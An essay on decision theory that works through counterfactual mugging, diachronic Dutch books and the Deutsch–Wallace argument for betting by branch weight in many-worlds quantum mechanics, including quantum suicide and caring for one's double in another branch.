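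The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose the coin landed heads. Let p be the probability that you would have paid on tails, given that you pay now, and let q be the same probability given that you refuse now. Paying is worth 10,000p − 100 dollars and refusing is worth 10,000q dollars, so paying is better if p − q is more than 0.01. A follower of EDT who has updated on the coin will therefore still pay if she thinks her two choices are even slightly correlated, so not every agent who updates ends up with nothing.

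Leong's first response was to state the refuser's principle more exactly: any fact you know before you decide must be true in every alternative you consider. If you know the coin landed heads, it lands heads in all of them. The principle leaves open whether to imagine your tails choice changing along with your heads choice. Leong preferred to vary the two choices independently, because an agent who used everything she knew about how she decides might be left with only one alternative.

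The commenter compared the two selves to identical agents playing a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, one with green walls and the other with blue. The wall colour doesn't affect how they reason, so we should still expect them to choose alike, and the coin seems just as irrelevant. Leong eventually conceded the point. An agent may know that she will make the same choice however the coin lands without yet knowing what that choice will be, and then it makes sense for her to treat the prediction as depending on her choice.

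The commenter also said that paying "logically causes" the prize, which is more controversial. FDT makes a similar claim, which requires an account of what would be true if a program gave a different output from its actual one. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argues that no such account is possible because the question isn't well defined. But the objection doesn't need logical causation, since the EDT calculation uses only the probabilities p and q.

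### Asking for $200 on one side

To weaken the correlation, Leong then proposed that Omega ask for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. Being willing to pay $100 no longer guarantees that you would pay $200, so he suspected that you would now have to think about whole policies.

An extra $100 isn't enough to do this. On tails, paying is now better for a follower of EDT if p − q is more than 0.02, where p and q are now the probabilities that she would have paid on heads. Someone who would pay $100 for a prize of $10,000 would very likely pay $200 for it.

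The two ways of deciding would recommend different choices if Omega asked for a larger sum. Suppose Omega asks for $6,000 on tails, and you think that paying on one side makes it 50 percentage points more likely that you would have paid on the other. The EDT calculation then favours paying on heads but not on tails. Policy evaluation still favours paying on both, because the two worlds are equally likely and paying on tails costs $6,000 in one and earns $10,000 in the other.

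| Policy | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $4,000 | $6,950 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |

But now the person who pays on both sides is no longer richer either way. If the coin lands tails, she has $6,000 less than someone who pays only on heads. Her policy is better only on average, and the refuser disputes that the average should matter after the toss. Unequal sums can therefore separate policy evaluation from reasoning by correlation, but the argument then loses the guaranteed gain that made it persuasive.

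The puzzle in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) separates them in another way. A thousand identical agents each know their own serial number. Each can pay $1 to volunteer, and if at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million. Volunteers get nothing. Before the agents learn their numbers, one of the best policies is for number 1 to volunteer and the rest not to, which is worth about $999,000 to each agent on average. Loops expects that agents following either CDT or EDT would never volunteer. Number 1 would be paying only for the benefit of others, like someone who pays Omega after tails.

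Leong accepts that paying in the symmetric case doesn't commit you to paying in the one-sided case. He still thinks that it removes the strongest objection to paying, and that an exception for cases like the prisoner's dilemma would be "an unprincipled fudge". But the exception is principled, because you can care about what you would have done in another world for its effect on what you get in this one, without caring about what you would have got there. Demski's distinction between all-upside and mixed-upside cases separates the two offers in the same way.

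A commenter suggested, without arguing for it, a compromise in which worlds that didn't happen count for something, but less than the actual one. This would usually favour paying Omega too. If the heads world has weight r and the tails world has weight 1, paying after tails is worth 10,000r − 100, which is positive whenever r is more than 0.01.

### Betting on the coin beforehand

Another argument is meant to make the payer richer either way in the one-sided case by letting both agents bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. Suppose the refuser bets X dollars on heads. The payer then bets X − 5,050 dollars on heads or, if that number is negative, 5,050 − X dollars on tails.

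| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser | X | −X |
| Payer | 10,000 + (X − 5,050) = X + 4,950 | −100 − (X − 5,050) = −X + 4,950 |

The payer ends up $4,950 ahead of the refuser on both heads and tails, whatever X is. For example, if the refuser doesn't bet, the payer bets $5,050 on tails. On heads she receives $10,000 from Omega and loses $5,050, and on tails she wins $5,050 and pays Omega $100, so she gains $4,950 in both cases.

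No bet can do the same for the refuser. A bet at even odds takes as much from an agent in one world as it gives her in the other, so the payer's two results always add to $9,900 and the refuser's to zero. The payer must therefore be ahead in at least one world.

A bet of $5,050 evens out the payer's results because it is half the difference between winning $10,000 and losing $100. A similar bet can give any policy with a higher average over the two worlds a guaranteed advantage. This helps answer people who object to paying because nobody actually receives the average.

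However, in Nesov's puzzle you first hear of the offer after the toss, so you never had a chance to bet. A payer who hasn't bet is $100 poorer on tails. If Omega had warned you in time to bet, you could also have committed to paying.

Even an agent who bet may doubt that she should pay. Suppose she bet $5,050 on tails and won. She keeps $4,950 if she pays Omega and $5,050 if she refuses. If she is someone who would refuse at this point, she would have lost the whole $5,050 on heads. Betting and paying together guarantee a gain, which gives her a good reason to adopt that plan before the toss, but after tails she would still have $100 more if she refused.

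### Diachronic Dutch books

Philosophers have long criticised ways of changing one's mind by showing that they lead to a sure loss. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable but which together guarantee her a loss. It is *diachronic* if the bets come at different times.

You can lose money by changing your mind without being irrational. Suppose you buy a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, because you think the probability of rain is 0.7. In the morning the sky looks clearer, so you lower the probability to 0.5 and sell the ticket for $50. You have lost $20 but made no mistake. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) explains that there is a problem if, when you bought the ticket, you were already sure your probability would fall to 0.5, because you then knew you would lose money.

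A complete Dutch book must make you lose whatever happens. Suppose you think there is a 0.5 probability that the forecast will be for rain, and a 0.8 probability of rain if it is. But you plan to give rain a probability of only 0.6 after hearing that forecast. A bookmaker can offer you three bets.

1. You buy a ticket for $80 that pays $100 if it rains. If the forecast isn't for rain, he refunds your $80.
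2. You bet $10 at even odds that the forecast will be for rain.
3. If the forecast is for rain, he buys the ticket back from you for $60.

Each bet is fair by your own probabilities when he offers it, but together they leave you $10 poorer whatever the forecast. If the forecast is for rain, you lose $20 on the ticket and win $10 on the second bet. If it isn't, you get your refund but lose $10 on the second bet.

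David Lewis proved that anyone who follows a rule other than ordinary updating is open to a book like this, as Michael Rescorla recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. Conversely, a theorem in *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) shows that an agent who announces that she will update in the ordinary way is safe from any finite book of this kind. An agent who chooses a policy by her prior is not at risk here either, because without a predictor the best policy prescribes the same bets as updating.

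The person who refuses Omega and the person who plans to misjudge the forecast can both foresee departing from a plan they think best beforehand. But the refuser updates her probabilities correctly. She also misses a gain instead of suffering a loss, so if she makes no bets she ends up where she started.

What the bookmaker knows also matters. Bas van Fraassen used a diachronic Dutch book to defend a principle called Reflection, which says that your probability for something now, on the supposition that you will later give it probability r, should be r. Reflection has convincing counterexamples, such as cases where you know that your later opinion will rest on misleading evidence. Rescorla argues that van Fraassen's book guarantees a loss only if the bookmaker never misjudges the agent's later probabilities. If he does misjudge them, he may not offer the last bet, and the agent may come out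 ahead. Lewis's argument for updating doesn't need a bookmaker who is always right.

In the symmetric offer, paying is guaranteed to leave someone richer only if the predictor is infallible, but it can still be better on average if the predictor sometimes errs. If Omega is right 99% of the time, someone who pays on both sides gets an average of $9,800 whichever way the coin lands, while someone who refuses on both gets an average of $100.

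A Dutch book is also weaker evidence of irrationality if it works only because the bookmaker hides something from the agent. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) makes this point about an agent who wakes up once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking. The evidence is strongest if she accepts a sure loss while fully understanding the bookmaker's game. By this test, the symmetric offer is a serious problem for someone who refuses on both sides, since Omega hides only its prediction, which that person can work out.

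But even a fair Dutch book may not show which choice was wrong. Once you have heard the forecast and given rain a probability of 0.6, the ticket is worth $60 to you, so $60 is a fair price to sell it for. Keeping it wouldn't get your $80 back. The Dutch book is a reason not to plan on adopting a probability of 0.6, but if that is your probability now, it is no reason to turn down the last trade.

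Arntzenius and colleagues go further in discussing their puzzles about infinitely many choices. They hold that if every choice in a pattern is rational, decision theory gives no grounds for criticism. They reject the view that the pattern itself is still irrational, because people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about patterns couldn't motivate anyone.

Someone who meets Omega without warning and has seen tails has only one choice to make. She has placed no bets and dropped no plan, so she has no earlier choices that could combine with this one to form a diachronic Dutch book. In the symmetric case, she can also consider the choice she would have made on heads, because Omega's prediction of that choice determines whether she gets $10,000 now. In the one-sided case, she wouldn't have faced a choice on heads, and what Omega would have paid her then doesn't affect the money she has.

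## A bet on a quantum measurement: choosing when every outcome occurs

When Omega's coin lands tails, nobody receives the $10,000 that a payer would have won on heads. Now suppose a quantum measurement replaces the coin. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes occur, and someone who remembers being you lives with each. It isn't obvious that odds make sense in such a universe, even for an ordinary bet with no predictor.

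### The many-worlds interpretation

An electron can be in a *superposition*, a combination of states that would normally exclude one another. Measuring its spin, for example, gives either up or down, but before the measurement the spin can be a combination of both. Each part has an *amplitude*, a number whose squared size gives the probability of that result. Physicists call this the Born rule. On the traditional account, measurement makes the superposition collapse, so only one result is real.

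In 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that there is no collapse. The equations then apply to the measuring device and the person reading it as well as to the electron, so the device and the person end up in a superposition too. According to the *many-worlds interpretation*, which grew out of this proposal, the world divides into *branches*. You see spin up in one branch and spin down in another. Each branch contains a *successor* of yours, who remembers your life up to the measurement. Each branch also has a *weight*, which is its squared amplitude. When a branch divides, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the original.

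*Playing games in many worlds* (Freiberger, 2013) describes a bet that pays you £10 if a particle's spin is measured as up and costs you £10 if it is down. In a single world, where each result has probability ½, the bet has an expected value of zero. In many worlds, you know beforehand that one successor will gain £10 and another will lose £10. You could still average the two results. But you might feel sorry for the loser and count her result three times as heavily as the winner's, which makes the bet worth ¼ × £10 − ¾ × £10 = −£5. Because both outcomes are certain to occur, it is hard to say which calculation is right.

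### Caring about your successors

In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2005), the philosopher of physics David Wallace describes two ways to think about choosing when every outcome occurs. On the *subjective uncertainty* view, which he shares with Simon Saunders, you should expect to become one of your successors without knowing which, even if you know all the physical facts. On the *objective determinism* view, you know exactly what will happen, because all your successors will exist. You look after them for the same reason people in a single world look after their future selves. When your successors' interests conflict, you have to decide how much each should count.

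Hilary Greaves (2004), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, defends objective determinism. She calls the number you attach to a branch a *caring measure*, because it represents how much you care about what happens to your successor there. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) also credits the idea to the physicist Lev Vaidman. Write m(b) for how much you care about branch b, and u(b, a) for the utility of what happens there if you choose act a. You then choose the act that maximises

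Σ_b m(b) · u(b, a)

This has the same form as expected utility, with care in place of probability. If $50 in both branches is exactly as good to you as $100 in the up branch and nothing in the down branch, you care equally about your two successors.

Greaves also has to explain how an experiment can support quantum mechanics if every result occurs somewhere. She points out that your caring measure fixes the odds at which you will bet. If you revise your confidence in a theory by anything other than ordinary updating, someone can offer you a series of bets that loses you money on every branch, like the bookmaker's bets on the weather forecast. *Probability in the Everett World*, a commentary on her work and Wallace's, asks what makes one caring measure better than another, since you could also care equally about every branch, whatever its weight.

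### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

In 1999, the physicist David Deutsch argued that only one measure is rational, the one that matches the branch weights. Critics found a gap in his proof, but Wallace, in *Everettian Rationality*, replied that the gap closes once you assume that many worlds exist. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, then turned the argument into a theorem. Four assumptions do most of the work:

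- *Ordering*: you can rank the available acts consistently, without going round in circles.
- *Diachronic consistency*: you agree with your successors. If the successor in each branch will prefer one option to another, you already prefer that she take it.
- *Branching indifference*: you don't mind whether a branch divides, as long as nobody's rewards change.
- *State supervenience*: your preferences depend only on the physical state that an act produces, so two ways of producing the same state are equally good.

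Wallace also assumes that you can arrange measurements with any weights you like, that your successors can erase information they don't care about, and that your preferences don't depend on immeasurably small differences.

Start with a spin measurement whose two results have equal weight. In the "up game" you get $100 if the spin is up, and in the "down game" you get $100 if it is down. They produce these states, where each bracket describes a branch and √½ is its amplitude:

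- Up game: √½ (up, $100) + √½ (down, $0)
- Down game: √½ (down, $100) + √½ (up, $0)

You care about the money but not about the spin. The argument then goes as follows.

1. After either game, your successors can erase every record of the spin. They don't mind doing this, because it leaves their money alone.
2. By diachronic consistency, you don't mind now whether they will do it. Each game is as good as the same game followed by erasure.
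3. After erasure, both games leave the same state, √½ ($100) + √½ ($0). By state supervenience, they are equally good.
4. By ordering, the original games are equally good too.

You must therefore care equally about two branches of equal weight. If up had weight 2/3 and down had weight 1/3, the games would still differ after erasure, because the $100 would be in the heavier branch in one game and the lighter branch in the other.

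To deal with unequal weights, Wallace divides the heavier branch. Suppose you get $100 if the spin is up:

√⅔ (up, $100) + √⅓ (down, $0)

The successor who wins can now measure another particle, with two equally weighted results, x and y, that she doesn't care about. This divides her branch in two:

√⅓ (x, $100) + √⅓ (y, $100) + √⅓ (down, $0)

Branching indifference implies that she doesn't mind whether she makes this extra measurement, and diachronic consistency implies that you don't mind now either. So your bet is exactly as good as a bet on three equally weighted results, two of which pay $100. Since you must care equally about those three branches, the up branch gets 2/3 of your care and the down branch gets 1/3.

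The same method works for any weights that are fractions, since you can divide the branches until they all have the same weight. Any other weight lies between two fractions that can be as close together as you like. More weight on a better result is always preferable, so a bet with that weight must rank between the bets with those two fractions.

Comparing acts with prizes of different sizes takes one more step. Suppose that having $400 in every branch is exactly as good to you as having $1,000 with weight ½ and nothing otherwise. Another act gives you $1,000 with weight 0.4 and $400 with weight 0.6. A successor with $400 would be just as happy to have $1,000 in half of her branch, by weight, and nothing in the rest. The act is therefore as good as having $1,000 with weight 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.7 and nothing otherwise. If $1,000 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, then 0.7 is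 the act's expected utility. Wallace proves that anyone who satisfies his assumptions must rank all acts this way, using branch weights where standard theory uses chances.

The argument needs both results to occur. In a single world, the up game and the down game also look alike after erasure, but only one result will happen, and if you knew which, you would bet on it. Wallace therefore thinks that no similar proof can work for a single world. In that case, most people just assume that you should bet according to the chances you know.

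### Counting branches

If you count every branch equally, on the grounds that the person in a low-weight branch doesn't feel any less real, you must give up either branching indifference or diachronic consistency. Suppose you get $90 if the spin is up. With one branch for each result, the bet is worth $45. If the winner then makes an extra two-way measurement, two of the three branches contain $90 and the bet is worth $60. She gains nothing from the measurement, yet you would pay up to $15 in advance for her to make it.

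You could reply that you like having more successors with $90. Wallace's main answer is that there is no definite number of branches. Branches separate by *decoherence*, in which interactions with the surroundings stop the parts of a superposition from affecting each other. This happens gradually, everywhere and all the time, so there is no exact point at which one branch becomes two. A slightly finer description can change the number of branches enormously while hardly affecting the total weight of those in which you have $90. Wallace compares wanting more branches to wanting to date someone whose body contains a prime number of atoms, because you can't do anything to bring either about.

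Even if branches had a definite number, counting them wouldn't be a good rule. In the unpublished paper *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), which he may no longer endorse, Wallace imagines a universe where branches can be counted but have no weights. A coin lands heads in one branch and tails in another, and then the heads branch splits in two. By the erasure argument, you must care equally about the two sides of the first toss, so heads gets ½. But if the same three branches came from a single three-way split, the two heads branches would together get 2/3. Once your successors have erased the details, both histories end in the same state, so a bet on heads should be equally good in each. Wallace concludes that nobody could act rationally in such a universe. Weights remove the contradiction, because a branch's weight doesn't depend on how many steps produced it.

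### Caring how the money is spread

As *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) points out, Wallace proves only that his assumptions imply the Born rule. You can still reject the assumptions.

Huw Price (2008) argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that you may have good reason to care how a bet distributes money among your successors, the people you become in the different worlds. Suppose you can leave $1,000 to each of your seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the other. The unequal will leaves nobody worse off, but many people would reject it as unjust. Price thinks you could feel the same about your successors. You can't be unfair to the people you might have become if there is only one world, because they don't exist, but in many worlds they all do, and rationality doesn't require you to ignore how you divide the money among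 them.

Price also asks why a branch's weight should matter. In a single world, you discount an unlikely loser because you are confident that he won't exist, but in many worlds he certainly will. Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his leg and that surgeons offer to replace it by copying his whole body and taking the copy's remaining leg. The copy will wake up with no legs. Price would be unhappy about this, and it wouldn't help to learn that the copy would wake up in a branch with very low weight.

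Greaves replied that, unlike the children, the successors are all you, so the choice is more like an ordinary gamble with your own future. Price answered that decision theory starts from what you care about when you choose, whether or not the people you care about are you.

Wallace can accommodate much of this concern, because his theorem lets you assign lower utilities to bad results. If you feel sorry for the loser of the £10 bet, you can give her loss a utility of −20 instead of −10. The bet is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, the same as when you counted her three times as heavily, but you are still weighting each result by its branch weight.

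This doesn't help if you object to inequality itself. Suppose two equally weighted successors will each have $1,000, and the one in the up branch could have another $100. She would want it, but you would rather she didn't get it, because you want them to be equal, so you violate diachronic consistency. Wallace accepts that an occasional conflict of this kind needn't be irrational. If you could copy yourself once and force the copy to do an unpleasant job, that might be callous but not irrational. But branching happens trillions of times a second, and he argues that you couldn't carry out any plan if you were always in conflict with your successors.

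However, your successor may share your concern for equality and turn down the $100, much as Machina's mother refuses to toss the coin again. The two of you then agree, but her preference violates state supervenience because it depends on what someone has in another branch. Price seems right that she isn't contradicting herself. Wallace's assumptions have much the same effect as separability in Hammond's argument, since each successor has to judge her options without considering the other branches. If you reject separability in a single world, you can reject it here too.

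Wallace has a better reply to a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a student prefers physics to history but would like one successor to study each. Wallace asks what would stop the successor studying history from switching to physics. If she would rather stay because a fair process chose history for her, then studying history after that process is a different outcome from studying history without it, and the student can give it a higher utility.

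An absolute rule against harming any successor is also hard to defend. Every option leads to disaster in some branch of tiny weight, so the rule would forbid them all. To choose at all, you have to decide how much weight a disaster must have before you should avoid it.

### Albert's and Kent's objections

David Albert suggests, as a joke, that he might care more about branches where he is fatter, because there is more of him there. He would multiply each branch's weight by his successor's body mass, then rescale the results to sum to one. If two equally weighted successors each have a mass of 75 kg, a $100 prize for one of them is worth $50 to Albert. If the winner grew to 100 kg, the prize would be worth 100/175 of $100, or about $57. Albert would therefore want the winner to gain weight and the loser to diet, although neither successor would want to. Wallace rejects the rule because it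 violates diachronic consistency.

*Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (2019) reports that the physicist Adrian Kent lists seven strategies that break the usual axioms of decision theory. He also imagines branching worlds generated by a computer, where the number of worlds is definite and grows with every split. If there is one heads world and one tails world, and the heads world splits in two, the proportion of heads worlds rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who cares about that proportion will therefore care about later splits, even if her successors don't.

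*Probability in two deterministic universes* (2018) argues that diachronic consistency fails in Kent's universe, so we shouldn't assume it for every theory with many worlds. In quantum mechanics, however, a split leaves the total weight unchanged, and the paper derives diachronic consistency as a theorem. This makes the principle more plausible for quantum branches, but it also means Wallace can't defend it merely as something any rational agent must accept.

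Kent also objects that some successors will see results that seem to refute the Born rule. *Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* replies that this could also happen in a single world, by bad luck. In Wallace's example, a government says it watches only one person in ten million, chosen at random and watched openly, but critics suspect it of watching far more. If you find it is watching you, you should conclude that it is probably lying, even though five or six people in Britain would wrongly conclude this if it were telling the truth. The comparison helps only if you may discount successors in branches of low weight, so it doesn't answer Price.

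The argument may also be circular. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), which follows a formal check of the proof, denies that the result shows it is rational to bet by the Born rule. It mentions a worry that decoherence, which Wallace uses to explain what branches are, may already depend on the Born rule. Physicists ignore the remaining overlap between branches because its weight is tiny, which seems to assume that low weight makes something unimportant.

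*Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) tries to derive the Born rule without relying on preferences. It starts from the moment after the world has branched but before you have seen the result, when you don't know which branch you are in.

### Quantum suicide

Some people think that believing in many worlds should make you willing to risk your life. *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012) describes a lottery in which two strangers each put $1,000 into a pot, and a machine then instantly kills one of them, chosen by a quantum measurement. The survivor takes the pot. Each player will have a successor who is $1,000 richer and none who experiences losing, so each may think she is certain to win.

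Suppose dying is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000, the figure used for the traveller in the desert. If you count both branches, the lottery is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $1,000,000 = −$499,500. It becomes a certain gain of $1,000 only if you leave out the branch where you die and give the other branch a weight of one. The philosopher David Papineau calls this "premature renormalisation". Your surviving successor can update this way because she has seen that she is alive, but you are choosing before the measurement and have no such evidence.

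You can see the mistake more easily if the machine doesn't kill anyone and the loser just loses $1,000. The winner still gets the same amount in a branch of the same weight. You should prefer the deadly version only if you would rather be dead than have lost the money. Wallace adds that someone who ignores the branches where she dies must be indifferent between getting a prize in every branch and getting it in a few while dying in the rest.

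Defenders of *quantum immortality* hold that you should always expect to survive, because you can only find yourself in a branch where you are alive. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts this, while Papineau, Wallace and the physicist Sean Carroll reject it. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent defence, argues that the Deutsch–Wallace theorem can't settle the dispute. The theorem specifies how to weigh outcomes once you have decided which ones matter to you. Someone who considers only her own experiences may deny that she has to weigh being dead, and consider only what her successors will experience, given that she has some.

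The paper seems right about the theorem, but the question it proposes doesn't give you a reason to play. Even in a single world, anyone who survives the lottery has won it, and hardly anyone would play for that reason. Many worlds would only add a guarantee that some successor survives. That is reassuring only if you care about having a surviving successor but not about the weight of the branches where you die. Few people value their lives this way. The paper also accepts that you may care about the people you would leave behind, and they will still exist in the branches where you die.

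### Ordinary bets

If the Deutsch–Wallace argument holds, believing in many worlds shouldn't change how you bet, as long as your utilities stay the same. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if the spin is up. You should buy it if up has a weight of 2/3, which makes the ticket worth about $67, but not if the weight is 1/3, which makes it worth about $33. Someone who believes in a single world and treats the same numbers as chances will make the same choices.

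Even if the argument fails, you may still choose by branch weights. Price mainly objects to the claim that you must, and Wallace shows that choosing this way satisfies all of his assumptions. But in all these bets, what you receive in one branch doesn't depend on what you would choose in another, whereas it could if a predictor linked them.

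## Whether it matters that the other world is real

Omega could replace the ordinary coin with a quantum measurement that has two equally weighted results, heads and tails. If many worlds exist, both results occur. You are in the tails branch, where Omega asks you for $100. Your double, who remembers your life up to the measurement, is in the heads branch. Omega gives her $10,000 if it predicted that you would pay, and nothing otherwise.

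The sums are the same as in Nesov's puzzle, but the person who would get the $10,000 now exists. In other variations, Omega simulates the heads world, or that world is as real as ours but completely cut off from it. If you should follow the policy that is best under the prior, none of these differences should change your answer. If they do, you are probably paying to benefit someone else.

### Your double in the other branch

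Paying doesn't make you richer, because the $10,000 stays in the heads branch, and you will never meet your double or be able to ask her for a share. Greaves's caring measure doesn't cover her, because it applies to your successors and she is more like a twin who parted from you a minute ago. You may care about her as much as you care about yourself, or less, or not at all.

Let λ be the value you place on a dollar for your double, compared with a dollar for yourself. If Omega is never wrong, paying is worth 10,000λ − 100 dollars to you, so you should pay if λ is more than 0.01, which takes very little concern. If you care about your double one fiftieth as much as yourself, you value her $10,000 at $200, which is more than the $100 you pay.

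If Omega is right with probability q, your double has the money with probability q if you pay and 1 − q if you refuse. Paying is better if λ(2q − 1) is more than 0.01, so λ has to be above about 0.0102 if q is 0.99, and above 0.05 if q is 0.6.

This calculation treats your choice as evidence of what Omega predicted in the other branch. A follower of EDT reasons this way, so she may pay for her double's sake even though she refused when heads was only a possibility. A follower of CDT still refuses, even if she cares about her double, because Omega made its prediction before the branches separated and nothing she does now can affect the other branch.

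The branches needn't have equal weight. If heads has weight w and tails has weight 1 − w, a policy of paying is worth 10,000w − 100(1 − w) dollars before the measurement. This is positive if w is above 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. Suppose that after the measurement you still use the weights but multiply your double's gain by λ. You then pay if 10,000λw is more than 100(1 − w).

| Your concern for your double (λ) | You pay if the heads branch has a weight above |
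|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.0196 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |

If you care about your double as much as yourself, you make the same choice as someone who evaluates policies. If you care less, your choices can differ when the prize is small. If Omega offered only $101 on heads, with equal weights, a policy of paying would still gain 50 cents on average, but you would pay for your double's sake only if your λ were above 0.99.

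The policy evaluator also doesn't need the heads branch to exist. If there is only one world and w is the chance of heads, she still pays when w is above 0.0099. Someone who pays out of concern for her double loses that reason if there is only one world, because she has no double.

### The quantum superteam

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* says the answer becomes more obvious if you think of the half of you who are collecting $10,000 in their own worlds, rather than a counterfactual winner, and "take one for the team". Another replies that he is "not in the habit of taking one for the quantum superteam". He thinks the suggestion doesn't solve the problem and only means that you care less about winning. The first commenter answers that every implementation of you is you, so paying is how you win on average.

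If your double were you in every way that matters to a selfish person, you wouldn't mind which of you had the $10,000. But most people would much rather be in the heads branch, since only the person there can spend the money. The second commenter therefore seems right that paying is a sacrifice. It may be a very good one, since you give up $100 so that someone with almost exactly your hopes and needs gets $10,000. But then you are paying out of generosity, and you can do that without deciding whether to judge acts or policies.

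Nesov had tried to prevent this in a postscript to his puzzle. He asked readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, by weight, so Omega pays the $10,000 almost nowhere. He explained in the comments that the clause "stops the excuse" that other real versions of you receive the money.

Suppose the heads branches have a total weight of one in a million. If you weight your doubles' winnings by that figure, $10,000 for them is worth at most about one cent to you, so you won't pay $100 out of concern for them. Someone who evaluates policies still pays. Before the toss, she didn't know which result nearly all the branches would share, so her prior for heads was one half. That prior reflected her ignorance of the branch weight, which is a fact about the world. If she had known that heads had a weight of one in a million, she would have used that as her prior, valued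 a policy of paying at about −$99.99, and refused.

One commenter objects that a coin that lands the same way in nearly every world isn't fair, so the puzzle contradicts itself. Others reply that calling a coin fair only describes what you know about it. This seems right, because people are willing to bet at even odds on a coin that has already landed under a cup. Another commenter's answer shows why Nesov needed the postscript. The commenter would be "perfectly happy" to pay if the coin had landed heads in about half of the worlds, because he would be giving money to the versions of himself there, but he would keep his $100 if it had landed tails in nearly all of them.

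### What you wanted before the branches separated

Before the quantum measurement, you want your successor in the tails branch to pay, since this is worth $4,950 to you on average. If she cares only about her own branch, she will want to keep the $100. Wallace's argument for betting by branch weight assumes diachronic consistency, which rules out this kind of disagreement between you and your successors, so you might expect his argument to support paying.

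But the principle requires you to prefer that your successors get what they will prefer, and doesn't say that they must do what you wanted. The successor in the tails branch will prefer to refuse, and the one in the heads branch has nothing to decide. Taken literally, then, the principle requires you to want a refusal even before the measurement, although this costs your successors $4,950 on average. Hardly anyone would accept that. Wallace was discussing ordinary bets, in which one successor's choice doesn't affect what another receives, a condition that fails when there is a predictor.

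You could reverse the principle, so that successors have to respect the wishes of the person they used to be. But Wallace objected to constant conflict, which would make planning impossible. Omega makes only one offer, so a successor who keeps her $100 can still carry out all her other plans.

The same disagreement arises with an ordinary coin in a single world, between you before the toss and you after it. If you should follow your earlier wishes when the other world is real, you should follow them in this case too. The existence of the other branch adds only one new reason to pay, which is that someone there needs you to be the kind of person who pays. You can give this reason any weight without contradicting yourself.

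### Counting a world that doesn't exist

If there is only one world and the coin landed tails, your paying doesn't get anyone $10,000. The natural objection to paying is that you shouldn't give up real money for the sake of someone who doesn't exist.

One commenter on Nesov's puzzle, who regards his other selves as different people, says he would give up $100 to stop one of them from losing $10,000. He probably wouldn't give it up to win one of them $10,000, although he might on a whim for a million. Nesov answers that in his puzzle "there is no alternative self", and that you can't trade with a fiction or sympathise with one. He thinks you make the sacrifice in the real world because your preferences cover more than the world you are in. According to another comment, an agent whose probabilities and utilities never covered worlds where the coin landed heads would have no reason to pay, and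 everyone else pays as a tribute to the part of their values that concerns those worlds.

The commenter isn't persuaded. He would count a person in another branch or inside Omega, but "there must be a someone". He thinks Nesov wants him to care about a person who is just like him except for not existing, and he doubts that this idea makes sense.

Nesov's answer avoids the objection about beneficiaries, but it may not give the refuser a reason to pay. Suppose you want an umbrella if it rains today, and the day turns out dry. You still think an umbrella is worth having on a wet day, but that preference gives you no reason to buy one now. Similarly, someone who has seen tails can still think $10,000 on heads would have been worth a risk of $100. She can agree with Nesov about what her preferences cover and still say that this preference no longer applies.

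A defender of paying would say that the umbrella case leaves out the predictor, and could add a shop that would have lent you an umbrella on a wet day only if you were someone who would pay it a dollar on a dry day. But this is Omega's offer with smaller sums, and someone who refuses Omega will also refuse the shop.

*Counterfactual Mugging: Alien Abduction Edition* replaces the imaginary beneficiary with a real one. Omega kidnaps you and an alien, then tosses a coin to decide which of you chooses. The chooser must either lose an arm or let the other die, and neither will remember it. In a version with money, the chooser must either lose $100 or let the other lose $10,000. Each of you expects to lose $50 if both would pay and $5,000 if neither would. The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which a random player is forced to cooperate.

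Its author admits that he had misread Nesov's puzzle. A commenter points out that his case would be a counterfactual mugging only if Omega also said that the alien would have made the same choice as you. The cases also differ because your payment really does cause the alien to keep $10,000, so even a follower of CDT will pay if she cares enough about the alien. Another commenter proposes a prisoner's dilemma that you play against the version of you who saw the other side of the coin, where Omega knows what that version would have chosen. This commenter takes Nesov's puzzle to be about not defecting against your "counterfactual cousins just because they're not real". But in this game, as in Leong's symmetric offer, your own payoff depends on what your other self would have done, so you can cooperate for your own sake, without caring about anyone who doesn't exist.

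### Paying as charity

Scott Alexander makes a similar comparison in a passage quoted in *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018). A poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. He says that before the decision, he resolved to give to the other if he became rich, as long as he predicted that the other would do the same for him. The other person became rich, so the poor person now asks him for money. Alexander thinks that people who pay Omega might agree to this too, if they ignore two complications: the poor person may not be able to predict anyone's thoughts, and he may not have resolved anything before he knew he was poor.

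Alexander connects this with the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. To find fair rules for a society, Rawls asks what people would agree to if they didn't know what their place in it would be. Someone who pays Omega does something similar when she judges her choice as if she didn't know how the coin had landed. Barnett makes the same connection by using "The Veil of Ignorance" as the title of his chapter on agents who refuse to condition on what they observe.

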